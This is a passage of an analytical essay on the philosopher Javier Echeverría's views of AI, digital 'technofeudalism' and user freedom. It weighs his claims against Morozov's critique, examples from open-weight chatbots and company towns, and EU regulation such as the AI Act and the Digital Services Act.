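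Their discussion of law adds to Echeverría's method of judging technology by many values by considering how those values might change. They wrote that a new technology may change only legal rules, or also the values behind them. They expected AI in court to strengthen the values of "codified justice", which applies fixed rules, and to reduce judges' discretion. Courts that valued fixed rules more would then want more AI. An evaluation made before a court bought the software could not be final, because after some years of using it the judges might give consistency more weight and mercy less.

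## Generative AI, European law and the claim that users are serfs, 2023–2026

In the essay with Ugalde, AI is mostly a useful tool with known faults. Echeverría was much less hopeful when he spoke about the companies that run it. Tono Martínez, in *Ciudad adentro en la galaxia rural*, a 2023 book based on an exhibition in Madrid, asked him whether anyone could escape "digital technofeudalism". Echeverría described Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as still going on, so the conversation probably took place no later than the autumn of 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The AI he had in mind sorts people and chooses what they see, but does not write to them. (The book's introduction mentions an "intrusion" by AI, but this is the editor's phrase.)

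Echeverría said that the social networks had themselves become robots since about 2005. A few people still give the orders, the designers and those who tell them which algorithms to build, but robots do the daily work on users' data and images and assign people to groups by their likes and behaviour. He saw a political danger in this because companies can now use AI to form collective subjects from outside, whereas parties and armies once used experienced activists to form a revolutionary movement. His example was Facebook's part in Donald Trump's election, and he added that the method had worked earlier for Barack Obama.

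The example is weak. Both campaigns used Facebook to choose whom to address, but nobody has shown that this decided either election, and being on the same list of likely voters does not make people act together. Echeverría himself granted part of this when he said that technopersons certainly exist but that it is doubtful whether "technosubjects" do.

His answer to the companies was a rebellion of users. He argued that in a networked society the power to change things lies with users, as it once lay with workers. He meant boycotts and other sudden joint actions, which can spread quickly and bring down even a large company, rather than a revolution, since Google is not a state. As an example of users innovating, he said that young people who wanted to avoid paying for calls agreed on what two or three rings would mean, and that this gave telephone companies the idea of text messages. That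 order is wrong, because engineers designed text messaging in the 1980s and the first message was sent in 1992, before most teenagers had a mobile phone. But the companies were surprised by how much people texted, which supports a more modest version of his point.

### Language as a technique

In *Tecnodiversidad* (2024), published when ChatGPT was already famous, Echeverría criticises "technologism", the belief that machines are worth more than traditional techniques because they are more efficient. He writes that today's world still has brick buildings, books, museums and legal systems as well as the internet and AI, and that even a mobile phone is useless to someone who cannot speak or write.

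He counts languages among the techniques that philosophers of technology have neglected. People learn to speak by practice until they do it almost automatically, and learning to read enlarges what they can think and express. He quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that to understand a language is to master a technique, and extends the idea to gestures, music and the formal languages of logic and computing.

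The passage bears on whether chatbots understand language, though it is not about them. Two years earlier, Echeverría and Ugalde had written that machines were far from fully understanding language. If understanding is mastery of a technique, a program that summarises, translates and answers questions well has mastered a good part of it. But Echeverría also ties speech to voice, gesture and a body that has learned to act in its surroundings, and a program trained on text has learned none of this first-hand. His view therefore replaces the question of whether a program understands language with the question of which techniques it has mastered, which seems to me more useful for anyone trying to test it.

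He treats the diversity of techniques as a value in itself, closely connected with the diversity of cultures, languages and living species. He took the word "technodiversity" from the philosopher Yuk Hui, who used it to contrast Chinese technologies with Western ones. Echeverría accepts that contrast but wants to include dancing, farming and domestic arts as well. This adds something to his method of judging technology by many values. A town council that was thinking of using AI to translate all its documents into Basque would ask about accuracy and cost, and on his view it should also ask whether its staff would go on writing in Basque. (The example is not his.)

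Echeverría's work on Leibniz has a possible link to AI, because Leibniz hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle disputes by calculation. Echeverría published a biography, *Leibniz, el archifilósofo*, in 2023. In a review of it, Rubio Juan (2023) includes being a precursor of computing theory, AI and neuroscience in a list of Leibniz's achievements, but neither attributes this claim to Echeverría nor connects it with today's systems.

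### Montevideo, August 2026

In early August 2026 Echeverría visited Montevideo for an event on what science, technology and society studies can contribute to the subject of AI, held at the Faculty of Information and Communication of the Universidad de la República. The university had already published a chapter by him in *Desafios sociedad digital* (2021), and the chapter's title pairs domination by digital technologies with "social empowerment". During the visit he gave an interview to the newspaper *la diaria*.

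Barrios (2026), in *“Somos tecnosiervos” y “en el espacio electrónico no hay libertad”*, opens with the question whether we are really free when we use a phone or a computer. Echeverría answered that we are not, calling people "technovassals, technoserfs" in a "feudal relation" with the big technology companies. He said that there is no freedom in electronic space because it is a system of domination, and that this space is now in command, both in major strategic decisions and in war. In Barrios's summary, the companies have made the internet a system of social and political domination in which users' data feed a new kind of exploitation.

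Much of this goes back to 1999, but the claim is now broader. In 2000 Echeverría used "teleserfs" only for the most dependent users and said that nobody became a serf in the street or at home. He now says that "we" are all serfs or vassals and that the electronic space controls the other two environments.

Echeverría has a point about war. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on the Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so the owner of a private network limited what an army could do. But some states can still command the networks when the matter is important enough to them. Swift, the banks' network, is one of Echeverría's favourite examples of a powerful network, yet in March 2022 the European Union ordered it to disconnect seven Russian banks, and it did.

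### Can freedom be a matter of degree and also be absent?

Echeverría had given a more careful answer to nearly the same question in Colombia in February 2019, when Duque asked him how freedom works in the third environment (*Libertad, pasiones y racionalidad*, Duque 2020). He said that freedom is a value and therefore always a matter of degree. He then borrowed the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between what people are able to do and what they actually do.

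Networks greatly increase what people are able to do, such as forming friendships, even close ones, with people from other cultures whom they will never meet. But what they actually do may shrink, because many settle into a group that thinks as they do. Echeverría regarded this as a free choice that leaves them with less freedom. People also need a device and the skill to use it well. He mentioned migrants who cross the Sahara and the Mediterranean and refuse to give up their phones even when they have lost almost everything else, because they need them to reach whoever is waiting for them. He contrasted these benefits with the companies' control over users, which extends to where they are and whom they write to.

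Echeverría told Duque that a person in the third environment was freer than a person in a city, but that one can be "freer and also more of a slave, both at once".

Taken literally, the 2026 claim contradicts this. The migrant's phone was still useful in 2026, and if freedom is a matter of degree, someone with more options has more of it. Echeverría's idea that every value has a minimum could reconcile the two claims, since "there is no freedom" could mean that there is less than anyone should accept. A user with thousands of options might still fall below that minimum by having no say in the rules.

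The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom fits Echeverría's 2026 words even better. For Pettit, people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still a slave. This would explain why Echeverría also speaks of domination, and how a user can be freer and more enslaved at once. But domination has degrees. A company dominates its users less if it has to answer to a court or if they can leave. Echeverría's words to Duque therefore support a weaker claim, that people have many new freedoms online and hold them largely at a company's discretion. I think this claim is true and still worrying.

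### Lords or ordinary capitalists

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked feudal comparisons of this kind in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, a 2022 essay in *New Left Review*. His main targets were economists such as Cédric Durand and Yanis Varoufakis, but most of the argument applies to Echeverría too.

A feudal lord could take part of the harvest through force and legal privilege without farming better than other lords, whereas a capitalist has to invest, cut costs and sell something, or lose to rivals. Those who speak of technofeudalism think the big platforms have returned to the lord's way of making money, by collecting rent from a territory they control. Morozov replied that these companies, unlike idle landlords, invest enormous sums in research and equipment. Google takes in data, but it also turns them into a product and sells advertising alongside it.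 Where the companies do use political power or take things without paying, this doesn't make them feudal either, because capitalists have always done both. He also thought the label made capitalism look better than it is, by presenting its ordinary behaviour as a return to something older.

Generative AI strengthens the objection. Its makers spend heavily on chips and data centres, undercut one another's prices and often lose money. Unlike most medieval lords, they have to raise capital from investors to keep their supposed serfs.

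Echeverría's texts don't contain a reply to Morozov, but they suggest one, which is that a company can be an ordinary competitor in the stock market and still be a ruler on its own network. He has never denied that the companies compete for profit, as capitalists do. He told Tono Martínez that they fight fiercely over audiences and advertising, that their profits rise with the amount of data in circulation, and that Musk depends on investors. His comparison with feudalism concerns how the companies treat users. They write the rules, users can only accept or refuse them, and there is no social contract.

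This reply saves the complaint, but it makes the word "feudal" less necessary. Nineteenth- and twentieth-century company towns had the same combination. The employer owned the houses, the shops and the streets, made the rules, and was as capitalist as anyone. They may be the better comparison, and they have a legal history that Echeverría could use. In 1946 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Marsh v. Alabama*, that the state could not punish a woman for handing out religious leaflets on the pavement of a company-owned town, even though the company had forbidden it. That is very close to his demand that basic rights should hold on private networks. (American courts have so far refused to extend the ruling to online platforms.)

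### Leaving for another fief

Unlike serfs, who could not lawfully leave the land, users can close an account. Echeverría had said in 2000 that a network is easier to enter than to quit. In the conversation with Tono Martínez he emphasized leaving more, with the slogan "we are migrating to another fief". He recalled that when Facebook, WhatsApp's owner, announced that it would move European users' data to the United States, more than 500,000 people, including him, switched to rival services, and that the company soon backed down.

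He seems to mean the new terms that WhatsApp announced in January 2021. The company postponed them for three months and later dropped its threat to restrict the accounts of people who refused, but it did not withdraw the terms. Half a million is also small beside WhatsApp's two billion users, and anyone who left had to persuade friends and family to move too.

His other example is more awkward for him because, by his own description, he had moved to one of Google's vassals. He had switched to Ecosia, a search service that spends its profits on planting trees, and he said that it lives in Google's shadow and that Google tolerates it.

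Chatbots are easier to leave, because nobody's friends have to move at the same time. Suppose a translator pays for a company's chatbot and is thinking of switching to an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the trained model for others to download and run. (The case is invented.)

| | The company's chatbot | An open-weight model on a rented server | An open-weight model on the translator's own computer |
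|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change or withdraw it? | The company, at any time | Nobody can recall the copy, but the server's owner can end the rental | Nobody |
| Who could read the texts? | The company | The server's owner, in principle | Only the translator, if the computer is secure |
| Whose rules apply? | The company's | The model's licence and the server owner's terms | The model's licence |
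| What does the translator still depend on? | The company for everything | The model's maker for a better version, and the server's owner | The model's maker for a better version, and a chip manufacturer for the machine |

The person in the last column is much freer than the one in the first, although a model that fits on one computer is usually weaker than the best ones that companies offer online. But Echeverría recommended this kind of independence to Tono Martínez well before local chatbots were common. He said people should keep files on their own disks, outside the companies' clouds, because without privacy we will be slaves. He spoke of "catacombs" in the digital world where a person can still be alone or with chosen company. This view is incompatible with the claim that there is no freedom at all in electronic space.

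His best reply would be that the translator has only changed lords. Large companies such as Meta and Alibaba have made many of the open-weight models, and each can decide not to publish the next one. This is correct, but the translator keeps the old copy whatever the companies decide, whereas a serf who left an estate could not take the land.

A stronger reply starts from technopersons. The translator can choose which AI to use but has no say in what other people use. An agency may let a chatbot rank job applications, and a bank may score loan applications by computer. The translator has no account with the makers of those systems and so can't leave by closing one. Neither open-weight models nor a rebellion of users would help much here. The word "serf" doesn't fit this case either, because the translator pays these companies nothing and may never have heard of them. Echeverría's point about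 companies making the rules still applies, and it is the part of his argument that most clearly supports regulation by law.

### European law

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its bans on certain uses and its duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

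Echeverría gives no opinion of the Act, or of the EU's data protection regulation, in his interviews with Duque and Tono Martínez. In 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act, he told Duque that the third environment should recognise basic human rights, wider than those people have in the city, and that at the very least someone should regulate the companies' domination so that users are not defenceless. These views are general enough that many supporters of the Act, and many people who think it useless, could agree with them, so they don't show what he thinks of it.

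Echeverría said that a user who accepts a company's terms lets the company choose the court for any dispute and gives up their rights as, for example, a Colombian. For consumers in the EU this is mostly wrong. They can sue a company in the courts of their own country, even if the terms say otherwise, whereas a serf in medieval England could generally take a complaint against his lord only to the lord's own court. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems could sue Facebook's Irish company in Austria over his own account. It did not let him bring claims there that other users had assigned to him, which was a setback for the sort of joint action Echeverría favours.

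He also complained to Duque that Facebook and Google had never told users that harassment was forbidden in their domain. Both companies had rules against it, though they enforced them unevenly. A year earlier, he had proposed that only a judge should be able to expel someone from a network. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint, because a company that has to stop systematic abuse quickly will sometimes have to suspend people before a judge hears the case.

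The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, lets a platform suspend an account but requires it to give reasons. The user can challenge the suspension through the platform, an independent dispute body or the courts. The dispute body's decisions do not bind the platform, so a user who wins there may still have to go to court.

The WhatsApp case suggests that regulators can achieve at least as much as users who leave. In September 2021 the Irish data protection authority fined the company €225 million for failing to explain clearly what it did with people's data, and WhatsApp then rewrote its privacy policy for Europe. The authority had opened its investigation in 2018, more than two years before the exodus that Echeverría remembered.
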